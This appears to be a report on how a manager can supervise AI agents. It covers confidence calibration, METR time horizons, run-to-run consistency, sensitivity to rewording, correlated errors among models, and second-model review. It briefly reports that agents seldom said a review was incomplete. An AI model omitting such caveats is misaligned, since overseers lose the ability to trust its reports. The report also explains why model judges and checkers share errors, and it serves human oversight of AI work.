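A supervisor could ask the agent to give its confidence as a number instead of interpreting its wording. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 models with six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

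The average does not show the hard-easy effect, a pattern psychologists also find in people, in which confidence changes too little with difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%. Nearly all of them were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

The researchers asked the models to guess how old a person would be at death, given the person's sex and a minimum age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%.

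Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. They did much better than the six ordinary chat models:

| | Average score | Average stated confidence | Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.17 |
| Chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.73 |

A value of 1 in the last column would mean that confidence didn't vary with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, had a value of 0.996.

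A supervisor can use an overconfident agent's confidence ratings to decide which items to check, as long as the ratings are lower where errors are more common. If the agent marks some items 95% when 85% would be right, and others 75% when 60% would be right, she can still start with the items marked 75%. Michael and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy across all the questions, which is encouraging.

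It may not extend to the faults that worry her most, though. In the life-expectancy task, the difficulty was visible in the question, whereas an agent that misreads a photographed bill may have no sign that anything is wrong. In another set of questions, the models were overconfident when rating answers that the researchers supplied, about half of which were fabricated. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) also found that larger models were significantly better calibrated when the question came with a list of possible answers, which invoices lack, while smaller models still struggled.

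These results leave open how well current models signal doubt. The newest models that Michael and colleagues tested, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025. The instructions for multiple-choice questions also told models to pick an answer, so the study can't show when they would have declined to give one. The best evidence on models from 2026 is the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues, in which agents seldom reported that a review was incomplete, so the absence of a caveat is a poor reason to skip checking an item.

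### Lay users and professionals

Almost everything in these experiments concerns members of the public. None of the five studies of human judgment recruited people for their experience in supervising AI:

| Study | Who made the judgments | AI involved |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | Online participants | Eight models, up to GPT-4 |
| Dreyfuss and Raux | Online participants and parents | ChatGPT 3.5 and Dewey |
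| Kelly and colleagues | Online workers | UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT |
| Anthis and colleagues | US adults | A diagram tool with induced errors |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Online participants, mostly without expertise | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small GPT-4o |

Professional training alone doesn't seem to stop people from misjudging AI. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 experiment in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. They also cite a study in which good AI predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight. But these professionals may have had little practice in judging AI.

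Familiarity with AI may matter more. In the diagram experiment, the people who lowered their bids after errors on easy tasks were those who rarely followed news or stories about AI. This is weak evidence about supervisors, since reading about AI is different from checking its work every day. Someone who has checked an agent's invoices for a year could have learned where that agent fails without any general theory of AI, though how much she has learned depends on the feedback she got.

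### What feedback corrects

In the trivia experiment, workers who learned their partner's true score after each set adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points out of 12 higher than equally accurate people. Feedback corrected their general opinion of the AI better than their estimates for separate topics, which stayed too close to the overall average.

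Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants more practice and a simpler pattern to learn. Participants delegated 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a random person or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the problems with a blue border and 23% of those with a green border, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI.

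At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each color. When the researchers named the AI Morgan and presented it as human-like, 55% of participants chose the best policy and 34% gave the AI every problem. When they presented the same AI as a "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave it every problem. The groups were small (59 and 58 people). In an earlier, larger sample, the black-box presentation also reduced the share who gave the AI every problem, but it didn't increase the share who chose the best policy. The researchers think that many of those participants hadn't realized which color was harder for people.

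Feedback worked for most people, even with Morgan. For the rest, the mistake lowered their expected score only slightly. Giving all 20 final problems to the AI would yield about 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy, and a difference that small is hard to notice from experience.

The bids for the diagram tool also suggest that people underreact to a track record. When the tool had succeeded on nine of ten diagrams, a bid of 27 cents for a 50-cent reward implied a 54% chance of success. After five successes in ten, the average bid implied a 42% chance, a drop of only 12 points when the tool's success rate had fallen by 40. This may partly reflect participants' dislike of gambling or doubts about their own skill, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves.

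The manager gets worse feedback than the participants in any of these experiments, because nobody tells her the right answer for every item. She learns only of the errors she recognizes in the invoices she opens. If she recognizes errors at the programmers' rate of 39%, an agent that gets 2% of its invoices wrong will seem to get 0.8% wrong.

A manager's choice of what to check can also keep her from correcting a false belief. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, an employer who never gives an AI any work can go on believing it is useless, because she never sees a result that would prove her wrong. Similarly, if an agent is as unreliable on one-line receipts as ChatGPT 3.5 was on simple sums, a manager who checks only the difficult invoices won't find out from her checks.

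She can avoid this by reserving some checks for items she believes are safe, but this is slow. If 2% of the easy invoices contain a fault and she opens ten of them at random from each batch, she needs about 15 batches for a 95% chance of finding one, even if she recognizes every fault. If she recognizes 39% of faults, she needs 39 batches, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by then.

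## Task length, repetition and rewording as guides to agent failure

Task length is the best candidate for a cue that could help a manager predict where her agent will go wrong from the first batch, without months of feedback. Long, complicated jobs give people more chances to slip, and agents fail on them more often too.

### Task length

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has the fullest measurements. METR, a research nonprofit, hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long most of the tasks take. It has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

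An agent's horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it works. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, and when it succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than the expert.

On the original set of 170 tasks, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, or 4 hours and 49 minutes, and on an enlarged set of 228 tasks at 320 minutes. METR (2026) then corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the corrected values for the larger set:

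| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

A manager who gives Opus 4.5 five-hour jobs should expect about half of them to fail. To lower the failure rate to one in five, she has to cut the jobs to 49 minutes, a sixth of the length.

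The two horizons are enough to reconstruct the curve, because the method assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles. For Opus 4.5, they fall by about 42%. This gives a failure rate of 7% on ten-minute tasks and 23% on one-hour tasks, about 3.3 times as high. Among the human cues that Bell and Williams measured, that ratio would fall between the worst time of day (2.4) and distraction (4). Task length is also easy to use, since the manager can guess before the agent starts how long the job would take a person.

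By a rough extrapolation of the same curve, Opus 4.5 would reach a 2% error rate only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The measurements for the longest tasks are also shaky. When METR added the Mythos Preview figure in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The figure's 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR estimated, rather than measured, the human times for 26 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements. Several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5,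 have no published horizon.

Most of these warnings concern the exact horizon, but a supervisor mainly needs to know that agents fail more often on longer tasks. She can still misjudge where the failures begin if she relies on the smooth curve. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay critical of the method, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, yet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none lasting two to four.

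A different test supports the cue. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on 15 models on GAIA, a set of 165 research questions at three levels of difficulty. All the models did worse on the harder levels. ChatGPT 3.5, by contrast, failed school mathematics problems at about the same rate however hard people found them. The results may differ because the tasks are hard for different reasons. A hard school problem may need one clever idea, while GAIA's harder questions need more steps and more tools, and an agent can fail at each of them.

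Task length is much less useful for choosing between tasks of similar length. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the manager delegated thirty such tasks, the agent would have no realistic chance of completing about ten of them, and she couldn't identify those ten by their length.

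### Long inputs and many steps

A long run is the closest thing an agent has to a long shift, because the text it has to process grows with every step. The agent doesn't tire from one job to the next, because each run starts fresh.

Longer inputs do seem to make models perform worse. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), researchers at the University of Illinois gave five models mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks with inputs of different lengths. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve every relevant fact. It fell by a similar amount when the facts came immediately before the question, so the models weren't simply overlooking facts in the middle of a long input. The researchers propose having the model copy out the relevant facts before it answers.

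Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, attributes failure to the number of steps instead. In one test, agents had to follow a hidden chain in which each link revealed the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two steps. With sixteen steps, the best model succeeded 33% of the time. In the other tests, shortening the history the agent could see made its performance fall faster as the number of steps grew.

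The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can do worse both when it has too much text and when it loses part of the record of its earlier work. The Illinois researchers lengthened the input but kept everything the model needed, while Mittal removed part of that record.

If each step succeeds with probability r and the agent needs all of them, it completes H steps with probability r^H. At 99% per step, it has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps and a 37% chance of completing 100. Mittal uses this formula to predict success on real work, but the predictions don't follow from it. The paper gives a 42% chance of completing eight steps at an average of 0.61 per step, while the formula gives 2%. The direct measurements are more useful, although they come from artificial tasks and mostly from old models.

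One pattern in agent failure looks a lot like fatigue. In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. But the first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it, so many later errors may have followed from an earlier mistake. A tired bookkeeper makes new mistakes in the evening, so her supervisor should check the evening's work. When an agent's long run has gone wrong, the supervisor should look for the first bad intermediate result, which probably came much earlier than the final steps.

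The manager can also avoid most of this effect by starting a new run for each of her 500 invoices, since they don't depend on each other. No invoice then comes at the end of a long run. If the agent does all 500 in one run, she has some reason to check the last ones more carefully. METR similarly says that, for its horizons, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A year-end reconciliation is harder to split, because each step uses the results of the one before.

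### Unfamiliar work

Unfamiliarity with the task, one form of inexperience, was among the strongest cues to human error. Agents also do much better in some fields than in others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software. When agents had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

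These models are from 2025, but the order should worry a supervisor who relies on human experience. Most office workers can click through a web form and few can solve contest mathematics, so if she had judged jobs by how specialized they are, she would have chosen the wrong work for these models. Which tasks are unfamiliar to a model presumably depends on its training, which customers can't inspect, so she has to test the agent on each kind of work she plans to give it.

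The new-hire rule works better for knowledge about the company. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little context could do in two hours, not to what someone who knows the project could. An agent that can match invoices may still not know that one supplier always bills twice in December and that the second invoice is genuine. A new bookkeeper learns this in the first year, but the agent still won't know it the following December unless someone adds it to the instructions.

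### A record of past successes

Supervisors relax once a worker has done the same job well several times. Researchers give an agent the same task repeatedly to judge how far to trust a run of successes. One measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in k attempts. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the share it solves in all k attempts.

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task and the runs are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is:

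0.9^8 = 43%

An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth would have the same average, and it would solve 90% of the tasks eight times in a row. The table compares these two agents with one in between.

| How the agent reaches an average of 90% | Share of tasks solved in all eight runs | Chance of repeating a success |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 43% | 90% |
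| Always solves half the tasks and solves the others 80% of the time | 58% | 91% |
| Always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest | 90% | 100% |

A record is most useful with the third agent, because once the manager has found the tasks that agent can't do, she can give them to someone else and rely on the agent for the rest. The first agent's record shows how often it fails on average, but not which job it will fail next.

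To see where real agents fall, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Besides GAIA, they used 26 customer-service tasks from a test called τ-bench, in which an agent handles bookings and refunds for an airline. They turned off deliberate randomness in the models where the settings allowed it. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, its consistency score is:

(2p − 1)^2

On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a task gets a consistency score of 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four runs agree, and 0.04 if only three do. The least consistent agent averages 0.55 and the most consistent 0.87. Since a task with mixed results loses either 0.64 or 0.96 points, 47% to 70% of tasks had mixed results for the least consistent agent, compared with 14% to 20% for the most consistent.

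In an earlier summary, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a lower range of 30% to 75%. Their formula at the time scored every task with mixed results as zero, and they have since corrected it.

An agent can get a high consistency score by reliably failing. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 16.7% of its tasks and scores 0.80 for this reason. The researchers didn't test people, so we can't tell how much more consistent a bookkeeper would be. Still, even with the most consistent agent, at least one job in eight could turn out differently if the manager ran it again.

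This suggests running each job twice and checking those where the results differ. That would catch some errors, but perhaps not many. Suppose the GPT-5 agent above succeeds half the time on the third of tasks where its results vary. Half of its first attempts fail overall, and a second attempt would succeed after only one in six of those failures. In the other cases both attempts are wrong, and the manager would notice only if they were wrong in different ways.

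### The same job in different words

A bookkeeper who can "match these invoices to the orders" can also "check which orders these invoices belong to", so supervisors don't usually think of the reworded request as a new task. But an agent can succeed with one wording and fail with the other.

Rabanser and colleagues had a language model reword each task's instructions five ways without changing the meaning, then divided the agent's accuracy on the rewordings by its accuracy on the original. They capped the result at 1. Scores on Princeton's tracker range from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent's accuracy was about a quarter lower on the reworded instructions.

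The agents handled technical problems better than rewording. The researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and in another test they changed details such as field names and date formats. Most agents scored close to 1 on both tests. A supervisor might well expect the reverse, since a failed tool seems a bigger obstacle than a change of wording.

Rewording hurt performance most on GAIA, while most of the leading models handled it well in the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading still leads to the right one. On an open research question, a slight misreading may lead the agent to run a different search.

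The manager therefore has reason to check more of the next batch after she edits the instructions, even if the edit looks trivial. She can also keep the wording fixed once it works. That is harder when the instructions come from many customers or colleagues who phrase requests differently, and the agent's record with one person's requests may not predict how well it handles another's.

### Accuracy and reliability over time

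These weaknesses are shrinking more slowly than accuracy is improving. Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and the quality of an agent's confidence ratings into one reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved only a little while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less consistent, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

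Accuracy is still some guide to reliability. The six most reliable agents on the tracker are also the six most accurate, though this is partly because agents that are confident and usually right score well on confidence ratings.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the original paper on time horizons, attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This seems to contradict the Princeton result because the two groups use "reliability" differently. An agent that recovers from an error and finishes a long task has become more reliable in the paper's sense. In Princeton's tests, it has become more accurate, and it becomes more reliable only if, for instance, it recovers and finishes on every run.

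Rabanser and colleagues give several reasons why they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, and progress in reliability isn't necessarily slow just because it's slower than progress in accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years, though they expect each further tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. The question could also stop mattering if accuracy became high enough, which they think means between 99.9% and 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

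### When the model changes

The manager's record describes the model that did the work, and vendors replace models often. GPT-5.4 came out three months after GPT-5.2. Suppose an old model fails on ten of the manager's 100 kinds of invoice and its replacement fails on five. If those five are among the old ten, her list of trouble spots still covers every failure. If they are equally likely to be any of the 100, an average of 4.5 will be kinds she stopped checking because the old model handled them well.

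New versions also improve unevenly. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 and the 80% horizon by only 1.4. GPT-5.4 has slightly shorter horizons than GPT-5.2. These estimates are too uncertain to confirm any of the differences, but they give the manager little reason to assume that a newer model is better at her particular work.

The software around a model also affects how well it performs. When METR moved its tests to a new system, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. Two, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the old system. A model's good record may therefore not hold when its tools or instructions change.

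A human worker changes more gradually, and usually improves when corrected. If a manager shows a bookkeeper that he misread a credit note, the bookkeeper will probably read the next one correctly. An agent starts its next run without the correction unless someone adds it to the instructions, so it may keep making the same mistake for months.

An agent doesn't have bad months or distractions at home, so while its model, tools and instructions stay the same, last quarter's sample checks are still good evidence about this quarter's work, provided the invoices are similar. After an update, those checks immediately become much weaker evidence, as the associate's good record did in *Hill v. Workday* when she switched to a new research tool.

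Rebuilding the record by spot-checks is slow. If 2% of items are faulty, a manager who recognizes every fault she sees still needs about 149 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 50 checks a month, that takes three months, as long as the time between the releases of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The manager could work more quickly by keeping a set of old invoices whose correct entries she knows and running every new version of the agent on them several times, with some changes in wording. Rabanser and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated testing. A program can compare the results with the known answers, so the test takes little of her time and its recognition rate is close to 1. The test can't reveal problems with kinds of invoice that aren't in the set.

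### Do agents' errors fall anywhere?

Schneier and Sanders claimed that AI mistakes come at seemingly random times and don't cluster around topics. The consistency scores on Princeton's tracker are a rough test of the first part. The most consistent agent succeeds 79% of the time. If it had the same 79% chance on every task, its expected consistency over five runs would be about 0.47, but it scores 0.87. The least consistent agent succeeds 50% of the time and scores 0.55, compared with the 0.20 expected if its chance were the same on every task. So failures concentrate on particular tasks far more than chance would produce.

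In the airline tests, every model's most frequent violation, as judged by another language model, was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A manager who can check only one field should probably check the amount.

The claim holds up better for the warning signs an agent gives. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. On the tracker, the chance that an agent rated a successful task higher than a failed one ranges from 54% to 75%, where guessing would give 50%. The most accurate agent, which solves 80% of its tasks, is at 54%. On the airline tasks, most models' ratings were of no use, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

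Task length is a better cue, but a supervisor who checks only long tasks would miss many errors. Suppose the manager gives Opus 4.5 a hundred one-hour jobs and four hundred ten-minute jobs, and it fails at the rates on the curve. If she checked fifty of the long jobs and recognized every failure, she would find about eleven, compared with five in a random sample of fifty from the whole batch. But 27 of the roughly fifty failures in the batch would be in the short jobs.

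## Shared errors across copies and models, and what they do to sampling

Because agents' failures concentrate on particular tasks, a manager can learn much less from a sample than he would expect from its size. Suppose fifty bookkeepers process twenty invoices each, and one of them reads a supplier's dates as day/month when they are month/day. He can get at most twenty invoices wrong. If one agent processes all 1,000 invoices and makes the same mistake, it may get every ambiguous date from that supplier wrong.

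Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than they would by chance. The usual formula for the chance of finding a fault in a sample assumes that errors are independent.

### Ten errors in a thousand invoices

Suppose the 1,000 invoices come in 100 batches of ten, and ten invoices contain an error. The manager has time to check 100 and recognizes every error she sees. She could pick 100 invoices at random, check all the invoices in ten batches, or check one invoice from every batch. The table gives her chance of finding at least one error.

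| Where the ten errors are | 100 random invoices | Ten whole batches | One invoice from each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten batches, one error in each | 65% | 67% | 65% |
| Five batches, two in each | 65% | 42% | 67% |
| Two batches, five in each | 65% | 19% | 75% |
| All in one batch | 65% | 10% | 100% |

Clustering makes no difference to the random sample, which is as likely to miss any ten invoices as any other ten. Clustering matters a great deal if she opens whole batches, which is convenient when each batch is one supplier's folder. If all the errors are in one folder, she has a 10% chance of finding all ten and a 90% chance of finding none. Taking one invoice from every folder is the best choice here, though opening 100 folders takes longer than opening ten.

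The effective sample size measures how much information a clustered sample contains. Let n be the number of invoices she checks, m the number in each batch and r the correlation between errors in the same batch. Her sample is then worth this many independent invoices:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0, errors in a batch have nothing to do with each other, and if r is 1, a batch is either all right or all wrong. An r of 0.5 is still a strong connection. With an overall error rate of 1%, one faulty invoice would raise the chance that any other invoice in its batch is faulty to about 50%. Ten whole batches would then be worth:

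100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 18

If she found ten faults in those 100 invoices, she would estimate an error rate of 10%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 3 if the errors were independent. At an r of 0.1, her sample would give as much information as 53 independent invoices, and at an r of 1, only as much as ten. Ten independent checks at an error rate of 1% would find at least one fault about 10% of the time, which matches the last row of the table.

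She won't know r in advance, but she can estimate it roughly by checking whether past faults came from the same batches.

### What counts as a batch

An agent's errors may cluster by how its answers were generated rather than by folder. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether one model's answers to different questions tend to be right or wrong together. Ali detected no pattern when the model produced each answer independently, but did detect one when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt.

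*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Copies of a small model made rough estimates of quantities, and their errors were almost uncorrelated once the researchers controlled for the question and the run. When they did not control for the run, the correlation reached 0.65 for one model, because copies in the same run shared a version of the prompt.

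These results concern chance errors, which vary from run to run. They don't rule out errors that a model makes every time, such as always misreading one supplier's dates. The manager therefore has to consider batches of invoices that the agent processed in the same run or under the same instructions, and batches that share a supplier, currency or layout. Starting a new run for each invoice keeps an error in one run from spreading to other invoices, but all the runs still share the instructions. If she can, she should sample invoices from every supplier and every version of the instructions.

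### Tracing a shared error

Shared errors also have an advantage, because finding one can lead to the rest. Suppose the manager's random sample of 100 includes an invoice with the day and month reversed. She can list every invoice from that supplier, correct the dates and change the instructions so that next month's invoices are dated correctly. Finding a digit that a bookkeeper mistyped doesn't help her find his other typos.

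If ten errors are independent, a supervisor who checks a random sample of 100 finds one on average and leaves nine. If all ten have the same cause, she has a 65% chance of finding at least one and can then look for the others, so she removes 6.5 on average. Shared errors can therefore be easier to clear up than independent ones, provided that she spreads her checks widely and asks what caused each error. Lacey's lawyers fixed only the two bad citations they knew about. When a supervisor finds an error in an agent's work, it is safer to assume that the same error occurs elsewhere until a search shows otherwise.

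She needs to identify the cause correctly. If the agent invents a different amount for each photographed invoice, she can find all the errors by searching for photographed invoices, but a search for one repeated wrong amount would miss them. The agent's trajectory may show the cause. Since she has changed the instructions, she should also sample again after the agent reruns the batch.

A supervisor can also miss every copy of an error for the same reason. If she doesn't know that a supplier writes the month first, she will approve the first reversed date and probably the next nine, so seeing more copies helps little.

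### Different models with the same mistakes

Dividing the invoices between models from different companies would reduce shared errors if the models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using data from two public leaderboards. One, run by the AI company Hugging Face, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions.

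The researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer to questions that both had answered wrongly. On Helm, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 percentage points more often, while sharing a developer added only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy added 5 points and a shared developer about 7. A customer who buys from a second vendor may be getting much the same model. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of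 the time, though the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would have:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

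Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with ten options. If they were unrelated, they would agree on about 81% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, the score is (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance. (The full version also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.)

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy but was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty explains little of the trend.

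Both studies used multiple-choice questions, so agreement on a wrong option may partly reflect how tempting it was. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked attractive. Invoices don't come with tempting wrong options, so these percentages may not apply to the manager's work.

### Panels of models

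Two 2026 papers apply the effective sample size to panels of AI judges, with judges taking the place of the invoices in a batch. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses.

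| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth this many independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

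When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

The three leading models in the third row come from different companies and were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Including weaker models adds different mistakes, but also more of them. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on the main test, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second test, about safety, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

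Errors in the answer key could account for some of the correlation among the best models, because accurate models all appear to fail when the official answer is wrong. Suppose the key to a two-option test is wrong on 3% of questions, and the models make independent errors and are right 95% of the time. They would score about 92%, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random changes to the key barely affected their result, but they checked this on the small models, which make so many errors that a few wrong answers in the key hardly matter. So the correlation of 0.56 may be too high, though wrong answers in the key would have to be common to explain all of it.

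*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) is weak evidence against the trend for more accurate models to share more errors. Among the 12 models it tested on commonsense questions, the weaker ones shared the most failures, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the rest. But it measured similarity by dividing the number of questions that both models failed by the number that at least one failed, and this fraction is higher for weak models even if their errors are independent. Two unrelated models that each fail 60% of the questions would score 43%, while two that each fail 10% would score 5%.

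### Groups of people

People who work together also share errors. Ten bookkeepers whose trainer taught them the wrong tax rate will all apply it, and an office that copies one faulty spreadsheet template repeats the faulty formula in every account. The associate in the New York case took the invented citations from another lawyer's brief.

Errors can coincide even without shared training. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote software to the same specification, but their programs had many failures in common. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and found that combining three agent-written versions by majority vote still improved reliability on average. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people's mistakes in everyday reasoning are consistent rather than random, and that language models share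 some of them.

The published figures don't settle whether people's errors are less correlated than models'. Kohli estimates that ten human judges are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. But Kohli drew the human answers from a pool without tracking who gave them, so the estimate can't show whether two people share a misunderstanding. Kohli also treated the pool's most common answer as the right one, so an error that most people made counted as correct. Both choices probably make people look more independent than they are.

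Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for people, a range taken from earlier research that used different questions. The paper defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). On this measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief, so part of the high correlation comes from the measure itself.

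The difference in scale is easier to defend. A trainer's mistake reaches the people she trained, some of whom will notice it or forget what she taught them, while a model's mistake can reach every customer who uses the model for the same kind of work. Kim and colleagues simulated a version of this in hiring, where each company interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 companies each used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the companies had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but shared errors could still cause a supplier with an unusual invoice layout trouble with many customers at once.

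### A second model as checker

A manager might have a second model check the first one's work and open only the invoices on which they disagree. Suppose each model gets 2% of the 1,000 invoices wrong. If their errors were independent, the two models would almost never be wrong on the same invoice, and the disagreements would expose nearly all of the first model's 20 errors. If the correlation between their errors were 0.56, as among the leading judges, the second model would also be wrong on about 11 of those 20 invoices. The manager would not open any of the 11 on which both models gave the same wrong amount.

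The roughly 17 disagreements would still be worth checking, because the first model would be wrong in about half of them, compared with one in fifty invoices drawn at random. The invoices on which the models agree could have an error rate as high as 1.2%, compared with 0.04% if the models made errors independently. She therefore can't skip these invoices and should keep part of her sample for them.

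The best direct evidence on AI review comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that, according to run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. One review by the same model in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the same model found 42.7%. If the two different models had missed errors independently, they would have found about 64% together.

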